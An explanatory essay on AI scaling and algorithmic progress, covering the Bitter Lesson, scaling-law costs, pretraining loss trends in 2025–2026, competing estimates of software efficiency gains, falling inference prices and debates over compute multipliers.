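The argument for relying on compute is older than these formulas. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. The scientist Michael Nielsen notes in a commentary that Sutton chiefly meant search and learning.

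Sutton argues that the available computation hardly changes over a single research project, so researchers get quicker results by building in what people know about the problem. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and before long a method that can use more of it overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton gives the example of chess, where many researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.

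The main weakness of this argument is that someone has to invent the general methods, and some use compute much better than others. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Neither design has rules of grammar or facts about the world built in, so Sutton's lesson gives no obvious reason to choose between them. Patel and Han argue that research on model design was valuable mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable at all, for example by keeping big training runs stable. I think Sutton's lesson still works as advice about what to invent, but it doesn't show that compute would have produced the same progress without the inventions.

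The economist Brad DeLong separately questions, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), over what range of problems Sutton's lesson holds. Sutton's argument relied on falling compute prices, but most of the recent growth in training compute came from higher spending. If spending levels off, the argument would still apply, but compute would grow more slowly.

### From lower loss to greater ability

A model with a loss of 1.960 gives the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 14.1%. Ten times the compute raises this to 14.8%, a gain that doesn't obviously justify the expense.

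A small drop in loss can reflect a large gain in a particular skill, partly because loss is an average over all tokens and any one skill affects only a few of them. Suppose 1% of the tokens in some text are the results of calculations, and a better model raises their probability from 10% to 90%. The model has gone from poor to fairly reliable at arithmetic, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.01 × ln 9, or 0.022.

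Small gains also compound over long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task in which every step must be right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *H* steps with probability *p* to the power *H*. The number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is therefore

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate on each step can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9% accuracy, it can complete a task of about 693 steps at the same success rate. A benchmark that tests single steps would show this improvement as a gain of less than one percentage point.

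Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first step almost perfectly right, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Even the best model in this comparison fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

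The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but in the experiments models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but having them reason before answering did. In a separate test of how many steps a model could carry out in one turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

Compounding is probably too weak to explain recent progress by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that errors per step fall in proportion to the loss above *E*. Growing compute fivefold each year would then cut errors by a quarter and lengthen feasible tasks by about a third annually. The time horizons METR measures have grown roughly fourfold a year or faster. The rest has to come from a stronger link between loss and errors, from better methods and data, or from training that the loss doesn't capture.

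Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). (Epoch AI lists o3 at 144.) Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A contributor to Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, writing in a personal capacity, also describes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. The contributor thinks better data is a more likely explanation than algorithms whose benefits grow with compute.

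### What scaling costs

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that scaling has worked but argues that it gives very poor returns. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points to a graph from Kaplan and colleagues in which halving the loss, from 6 to 3, took a million times the compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than the model before, but each took about 70 times as much compute. Ord argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of performance, but that the next improvement still multiplies the compute needed.

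The 20th power exaggerates the problem because it includes loss that no model could remove. If *E*, the irreducible loss, is 1.82, a loss of 1.96 cannot fall by half. By the corrected formula, halving only the part above *E* takes about 49 times the compute, which corresponds to a power between 5 and 6. Ord also reads a bend in Hoffmann and colleagues' curve as a sign of even worse scaling, but an irreducible term would produce a bend like that anyway. Still, a 49-fold increase in compute is very large for halving anything, so Ord's basic point holds.

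Ord also makes a more important reply, that usefulness may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. A system that could replace a large share of human labour would justify an enormous training bill. In a discussion with Ord, Ben West cited OpenAI's claim that stronger models bring in the revenue that pays for more compute. OpenAI's graphs showed both compute and revenue roughly tripling each year. West noted that a simple reading of METR's results suggests otherwise. If a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, it can't justify more than twice the compute. But West thought this reading was probably too simple.

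Ord answered that revenue was probably driving compute, since companies with more income can afford more chips (Tremlett and Ord, 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*). That is a good objection to OpenAI's graphs, but it doesn't answer West's main question. Neither Ord nor West had direct evidence of how a model's value changes with its capability.

Ord expects the boost from adding compute to become about half as important as it has been, with appreciable slowing in 2027 or later. This forecast doesn't require the scaling laws to fail, and Ord is neutral about whether they will continue. The limits on chip supply and spending suggest a similar date for the slowdown.

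### Pretraining gains in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 there were good reasons to suspect that gains from pretraining were slowing. GPT-4.5 was a very large model, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Google's Gemini 3, released later that year, was evidence against a slowdown. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited its large gains to better pretraining and post-training, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, though developers have an interest in making such claims.

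OpenAI provided much better evidence in November 2026, when it published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI measured every model on the same code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). These figures can't be compared with those in the table above, because code and ordinary text have different losses.

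In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) argues from the OpenAI data that pre-training has not plateaued, and the data does seem to show this. The loss of Anthropic's models has been falling too. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

OpenAI's chart doesn't show whether the returns to compute have improved, because it plots loss against time and so mixes larger runs with better methods and data. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI developer Magic, comes closer to isolating compute because it reports results for one training recipe at four sizes. Loss on unseen code falls from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte as compute rises from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP in tenfold steps. The last fall is less than half the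 size of the one before, so returns to compute are still diminishing.

OpenAI's sudden acceleration may also be partly a recovery. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits GPT-5's relatively small size and the much larger run behind GPT-6 Astra. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should start falling more slowly once the company has used up that backlog.

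## Algorithmic efficiency and how it is measured

Better training methods and data let a developer train an equally good model with fewer arithmetic operations. This is software progress, which many researchers call algorithmic progress, though that name leaves out the data. They measure it in units of compute so they can compare it directly with growth in the size of training runs.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

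The compute-equivalent gain from an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. Suppose a developer's 2025 training recipe needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score, and its 2026 recipe needs only 4 × 10²⁴. The compute-equivalent gain is 5. If the developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the new recipe, the model should be about as good as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using the old recipe. The new model's effective compute is therefore 10²⁶ FLOP, its training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain.

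Growth rates multiply in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives an example in which available compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year. Frontier training compute grew faster than that from 2020 to early 2025, at about fivefold a year. At that rate, software progress of 3× a year would make effective compute grow 15-fold a year, and progress of 10× a year would make it grow 50-fold.

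OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on the MMLU exam. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho converts this difference into compute using how MMLU scores rose with training compute across OpenAI's models. This gives an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over five years.

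Such a conversion always involves a training run that nobody carried out, in this case GPT-3's recipe at a much larger scale. Researchers can train a few small models with the old recipe and extrapolate, but the answer depends on the scale they choose, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this point to Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for 2017 to 2025. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months if compute grew as it actually did, but only every 13 months if it stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

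### Cheaper training, cheaper use and new abilities

People use "algorithmic progress" to mean three different things: training a model to a given level of performance with less compute, running a model of a given level for less money, and gaining abilities that older methods could not have produced on any budget.

Training and running costs can move in opposite directions. In the scaling-law example earlier, halving the size of a model halved the compute needed to run it but raised the training compute by 26%. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, describes the reverse case. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. But it cost more to run, because its price per token was similar and its answers used many more tokens.

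Compute-equivalent gain can't measure new abilities. A text-only model can't describe a photograph however much compute goes into its training, so a method that adds vision has an infinite compute-equivalent gain on that task. Measuring progress by running costs has the same problem. METR pointed out in a July 2026 note that the spending needed to reach a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score.

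In less extreme cases, the old method could reach the target only with an absurd amount of compute, so estimates depend heavily on the target. For the first well-known estimate, Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 image-recognition models and found that matching AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months. Epoch AI later showed that choosing an easy or a hard target could change such an estimate about tenfold. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods don't save much, whereas with a hard target almost all the improvement counts as better software.

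### Following the cheapest model

Hernandez and Brown's method is the simpler of the two in use. A researcher picks a benchmark score, records the least training compute that any model had needed to reach it by each date, and fits a line to the logarithm of that compute over time. The slope gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed to reach that score falls.

Scher, whose post the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also published, did this for language models released from 2023 to 2025. The scores came from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute figures mostly from Epoch AI. The training compute needed to score at least 20 fell 8.6-fold a year, compared with 16.5-fold for a score of 40 and 11-fold for 55. But it fell 210-fold a year for 25, nearly 30,000-fold for 45 and only about twofold for 50, where the line had just two points.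 The median was 16-fold. An average using weights Scher chose by judgment was 57-fold, the source of the title's 60×.

The method is very sensitive to errors because it keeps only record-holders. If someone underestimates a model's compute, that model may set a false record, while an overestimate usually has no effect. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× because the database had wrong figures for two small models. The first model to reach a score can also distort the slope if it was inefficient. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute, a drop too large to reflect discoveries made in that week.

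A critic in the comments argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both widely seen as inefficient, accounted for the result. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The critic conceded the point about the two models but still considered the method unreliable, because choices that shouldn't matter much changed the results a lot. Despite this disagreement, their forecasts for the year to September 2026 were fairly similar. Scher expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold, and the critic expected it to fall about 13-fold.

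### Fitting a statistical model

The other method is to fit a formula relating performance to both compute and date. It can use every model with suitable data, but it requires assumptions about how compute and software combine.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added the date to the scaling law from the previous section:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_y (Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_y (Y-Y_0)}$$

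Here *Y* is the year of release and *Y*₀ a reference year. The two new constants, α<sub>y</sub> and β<sub>y</sub>, measure how fast the losses from limited model size and limited data, respectively, shrink over time at a fixed model and dataset size. One year of progress reduces the data term as much as multiplying the dataset size by exp(β<sub>y</sub>/β). Using models from 2012 to 2023, the paper found that the pretraining compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year.

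Ho and colleagues took a different route in 2025, using the capability scores that underlie the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where *k* is the return to compute and *b* is the quality of the software. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same *C* with exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within a family, which share a training recipe. This gave an average of 0.168. They then worked out *b* for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

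The weak point is *k*, which comes from just 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The first generation gives a rate of 5× a year, the second 4× and Llama 3.1 20×. When compute appears to help less, the formula attributes more of the observed improvement to software. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different and trust its result less.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizons instead of benchmark scores. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the horizon grew roughly as the 0.454th power of training compute, so ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long. With *A* for software efficiency, *Y* now for the time horizon and *C* for training compute, their estimate follows from

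$$\frac{d\ln A}{dt} = \frac{1}{0.454}\,\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} - \frac{d\ln C}{dt}$$

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold a year, which requires effective compute to grow by roughly 3.3^(1/0.454), or nearly 14-fold. If training compute grows fourfold, software has to supply the remaining factor of about 3.4, close to the 3.5 from the paper's own fit. With an exponent of 0.35 instead of 0.454, software would have to supply a factor of more than 7, and the data do show some levelling off for the largest models.

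### The estimates and why they differ

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Cheapest image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model of pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model of benchmark capability | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
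| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model of time horizons | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Scher (2025) | Cheapest language models, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI (2026) | Judgment based on the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different things. The 2024 estimate deliberately left out post-training, while Ho's best guess of 10× includes it. The estimates from 2025 capture some gains from post-training, but developers publish so little about the compute they use for it that nobody can measure its contribution properly.

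Missing compute figures also affect which models researchers can compare. OpenAI's o1 was probably the first model to perform at about Grok 3's level, and it plausibly used less compute. Without a good compute estimate for o1, Grok 3 became the starting point, which made progress at that level look faster. But Scher's critic would generally expect missing data on proprietary models to make progress look slower, because such models tend to be efficient and including them would reduce the lowest compute figures.

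Training aimed at benchmarks makes software progress look faster than it is. Developers tune new models for tests that didn't exist when older models came out. For example, the index Scher used gives a lot of weight to tool use, but hardly anyone was training models to use tools two years earlier. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, so some of the apparent saving in training compute comes from using more compute at inference. Ho thinks benchmark tuning justifies only slightly more scepticism, since models generalise to some extent.

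### Whitfill's objection

The 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good software in any given year. But GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI and xAI had different methods and data. Attributing the gap to progress over time would imply a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

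Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that differences in developers' methods bias the estimate if they are correlated with how much compute or data developers use. Suppose the developers with the largest datasets also have the best methods, perhaps because they have the money and engineers for both. The formula contains no measure of a developer's methods, so the benefit of better methods is attributed to the extra data. The estimated return to data, β, is then too high, and the estimate of software progress is too low. The bias is reversed if developers with better methods choose smaller datasets because they can win without large ones.

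The bias could be large. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, Whitfill estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers' methods differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

The 2024 paper's estimate of software progress may be too high. Its estimate of β was about 0.04, but controlled experiments put β at about 0.37. Since the software growth rate is β<sub>y</sub> divided by β, a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Applied to the whole estimate, this correction would reduce 3× a year to about 1.13×.

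The full correction is hard to believe. At 13% a year, five years of progress would make training less than twice as efficient, but the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b suggests a gain of at least 32-fold. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its data.

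The objection applies less to the two statistical estimates from 2025, because they measure the return to compute within model families that share a recipe, but they depend on very few models. An experiment that applied old and new recipes at several large scales would avoid both problems, but it would be expensive.

### Catch-up and progress at the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. A frontier developer instead wants to know how much more capable a model its next large training run would produce with better software.

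Catching up to a capability should usually be easier than reaching it first, because the later developer knows that the goal is possible, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Training on another model's outputs (distillation) can greatly reduce the compute needed to match that model, but it doesn't by itself let the developer surpass it, so Ho and colleagues left out models they believed to be distilled. Scher considers that unprincipled for measuring catch-up, since developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Each choice suits its author's question, but outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled.

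Scher's 16× is explicitly a catch-up rate, so it should not be multiplied by the growth in compute to predict how fast the frontier will advance. The estimates of 3.5× and 6× suit that purpose better, though they probably miss some of the recent gains from post-training. Ho's 10× is a reasonable guess for all software progress, including post-training, but the evidence behind it can't rule out a rate of 3×. There is stronger evidence that the rate is at least severalfold a year, because quite different methods all support that conclusion.

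### Falling prices

Prices are much easier to observe than training compute, because companies publish them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

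In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents. The cost per question fell 725-fold, equivalent to roughly 80-fold a year.

The cost of a given score initially falls 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, which competition and better technology then remove. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than gains in efficiency.

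Even without such premiums, price would be a poor guide to training efficiency, because it depends on the cost of chips, the software that runs the model and the seller's choice of profit margin. Companies with patient investors can sell at a loss.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms. It found that the price of running a benchmark at a fixed level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. To limit the effect of competition, it then looked only at open models. Many companies can host the same open model, which should keep its price close to the cost of running it. After the paper also divided out the falling cost of hardware, a fall of about 3-fold a year remained.

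This matches the 2024 estimate for pretraining, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both figures alongside a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the 2024 figure of 3× describes the arithmetic needed to train a model and the other 3× figure describes the cost of using one, and these can change at different rates.

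The result also depends on which price is measured. Scher calculates that the lowest price per token for a given score fell 37-fold a year at the median, several times faster than the cost of running the benchmarks. Reasoning models use many more tokens per answer, so they can be expensive to run even when the price per token is low.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found much slower declines in the listed prices of more than 3,000 models. The price of a given model, tracked month to month, fell by only about 10% a year. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, prices roughly halved each year. This differs from Roodman and Bye's 13-fold figure probably because Zhu's index reflects prices across the market, including many far above the lowest. The quality-adjusted estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked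 into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the yearly price change by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, two-thirds of the size of the estimate.

Zhu found that the price buyers pay per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than the price per token fell. Buyers can also spend more while the price of a fixed capability falls, because they move on to harder work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that the new tasks models can do often need more steps, and the customer pays for those steps every time.

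## Where the efficiency gains come from

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in early 2019. If software had improved 10-fold a year, the newer training recipe would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Anson Ho raises this puzzle in the Epoch AI essay that offers the 10-fold guess. Better data probably explains part of it. A few inventions that save more compute in larger training runs may explain another part. Such scale-dependent improvements keep raising measured efficiency as runs grow, even if nobody invents anything new.

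### Small inventions at a fixed scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 statistical study implies for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that swap one part of a model for an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach a given loss. They used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.5% for the correct token.

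Most of the newer parts saved little. A better way of representing token order saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) saved a factor of 1.17. Rescaling the numbers before, rather than after, each layer's main calculation saved a factor of 1.87. AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, saved a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent.

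The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings from four newer parts gives 3.55×, but the measured saving from all four together was only 1.33×. When Gundlach and colleagues included the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the separate savings multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured saving was 7.9×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might drive worse than a real Model T because the engine doesn't suit the other parts. Swapping one part at a time can therefore exaggerate what each part contributes.

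Small inventions account for more of the efficiency gains in a public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contributors compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. That is a 31-fold gain, compounded from an average of less than 5% per record. But most of the ideas weren't new. Methods copied from elsewhere contributed 6.7×, adapted methods 3.0× and new inventions only 1.6×. METR (2026) estimated that each additional 1% gain costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

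The ablations probably missed some real progress. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach calculates that the ablations imply a 2.85× gain from 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun implies 6.77×. Some speedrun tricks work only at one model size, which would explain part of the difference, but Gundlach also thinks the ablations left out some innovations. Even with the higher figure, small inventions fall far short of explaining a 22,000-fold gain.

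### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted the rest with a power law in training compute *C*:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-a}$$

The exponent *a* was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so to keep matching the Transformer's loss, the LSTM's compute must grow as the 1.39th power of the Transformer's (0.093 divided by 0.067). The ratio of the two, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain, grows as the 0.39th power of the Transformer's compute, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase. This accounts for the rise in the gain from 7.9× at the easier loss target (5.3) to 29× at the harder one (4.4). Going back to the older Transformer parts barely changed the exponent, so the newer ones seem to save about the same proportion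 of compute at every scale.

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes together | 3,360× | 100% |

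The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply. By contrast, the 2024 study estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, according to MIT CSAIL. Commentary on this work, including Ho's essay, often quotes a total gain of more than 20,000×, which comes from an earlier version of the paper and a larger training run.

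The total is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays fixed and the difference between the two exponents changes by 25% in either direction, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. The LSTM's exponent is less certain than the Transformer's, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and did little comparable work on LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might scale better.

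The 3.7× for Chinchilla's split comes from a formula rather than an experiment, and it assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's advice. It also uses the original Chinchilla constants, and the corrected ones give about 2.4×. This would attribute more of the gain to the Transformer and less to Chinchilla's split, but leave their combined share at 88%.

That share is more robust than the total. Even if small, scale-independent inventions explained the entire 6.5-fold gap between 3,360× and 22,000×, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction would still account for 72% of the gains. The share could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2× gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰.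 Reclassifying the original 2× as scale-dependent would alone raise the share from 88% to about 97%.

### Why the starting point matters

Scale-dependent improvements make the measured rate of progress depend on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a developer stops inventing new methods and trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with the same recipe but 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. In the first year, an LSTM would need 100 times as much compute to match the model, and a standard Transformer would need twice as much.

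| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a standard Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 100× | 2× |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 163× | 2× |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10²² | 266× | 2× |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10²² | 433× | 2× |

The starting values are invented, but the growth in the third column is the 63% a year that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for this case. A researcher who compares the models with LSTMs will correctly measure rapid algorithmic progress, and one who compares them with standard Transformers will correctly measure none. The developer's recipe is no better in year 3 than in year 0, so if compute stopped growing, the gain over an LSTM would stay at 433×.

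A high past rate is therefore weak evidence that research would keep producing gains as quickly without larger training runs. A reader of an essay on this subject by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the 2024 study included many models from after the switch to Transformers. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the study's formula should have shown no progress among them. The objection is right in principle, but compute and release date rose together in the data, which makes their effects hard to separate.

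### Finding improvements that need scale

Developers may also need large training runs to discover the best improvements. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides past advances into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly in large models. Three of the first kind together gave a gain of about 3.5× on a 165-million-parameter model. Advances that depend on scale can give 10× to 50× or more.

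One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while processing text. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, so its value became clear only as models grew. Josephson concludes that the improvements that help large models most also need the most compute to find and validate.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also noted that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed despite fewer runs at the frontier scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to identify many promising ideas.

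The two biggest changes in Gundlach and colleagues' study support different sides of this argument. The Transformer already had a 7.9-fold advantage in runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single H100 running near full speed could perform in seconds. The Chinchilla correction made little difference in the range Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and Hoffmann and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs to find it. So compute seems to be needed more for confirming how much an improvement helps at scale than for noticing it. Josephson's classification also relied largely on published work, and its experiments used only one model size.

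### Amodei's compute multipliers

Dario Amodei describes a much steadier flow of inventions in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. In early 2025 he guessed that the total was about 4× a year. A company could reach that with one 2× discovery and four of 1.2×. The overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found wouldn't reduce this total if the company measured each change on top of its latest recipe.

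Byrnes doubts this estimate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes divides progress into five kinds:

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | Model design, parameter-adjustment rules | The Transformer, plus about 10× since 2018 |
| Longer inputs | Less memory use on long texts | Very important, but hard to quantify |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster chip code, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, but with a ceiling |
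| Data | Expert-written, filtered or AI-generated text | Important, but hard to quantify |
| New abilities | Reasoning, images, tool use | Not really measurable as efficiency |

The 10× for core methods is a rough guess. It combines about 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2× for methods they didn't test.

At 4× a year, seven years of progress would come to about 16,000×, and Byrnes can't find improvements in core methods anywhere near that large. Byrnes suspects that some multipliers count the same gain twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and communication delays between them reduce utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%. The company can now do twice as much computation as before. If it counts 2× for the chips and another 1.5× for the engineers' work, it arrives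 at 3×. The engineers' work was valuable, but it only recovered the utilisation lost when the chips were added.

Some evidence supports this suspicion. Figures posted by a reader under Byrnes's essay show that utilisation in well-documented training runs stayed between 30% and 55% from 2019 to 2025. Much of the optimisation work therefore seems to have offset the growing difficulty of using more and faster chips. Amodei also lists new hardware as one reason training gets cheaper, and says that an older estimate of 1.68× a year left out "efficiency and hardware". If the 4× includes the 1.49-fold annual gain in chip performance per dollar, only about 2.7× remains for software.

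The best reply to Byrnes is that Amodei gave 4× as the rate "today", not as an average over seven years. Byrnes finds a large acceleration unlikely because the easy discoveries should have come first. But far more researchers now work on these problems, which could outweigh that effect. Another critic listed more than a dozen methods in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and valued one of them, the Muon optimiser, at about 2× on its own. (Gundlach replied that their study deliberately stopped in 2023.)

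Amodei can also see unpublished methods, while Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. A total gain of 4× a year is plausible if it includes better data and hardware. The public evidence points to a lower rate for core learning methods alone.

### Nanochat and the cost of matching GPT-2

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Karpathy has published nanochat, a program for training small chat models cheaply. By January 2026, nanochat could train a model that beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, for about $73, or about 1/600 of the cost of training GPT-2.

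Byrnes suggests this factor could combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from optimisation and 8× from better data, which multiply to 600×. These are guesses, but the available records allow a partial check.

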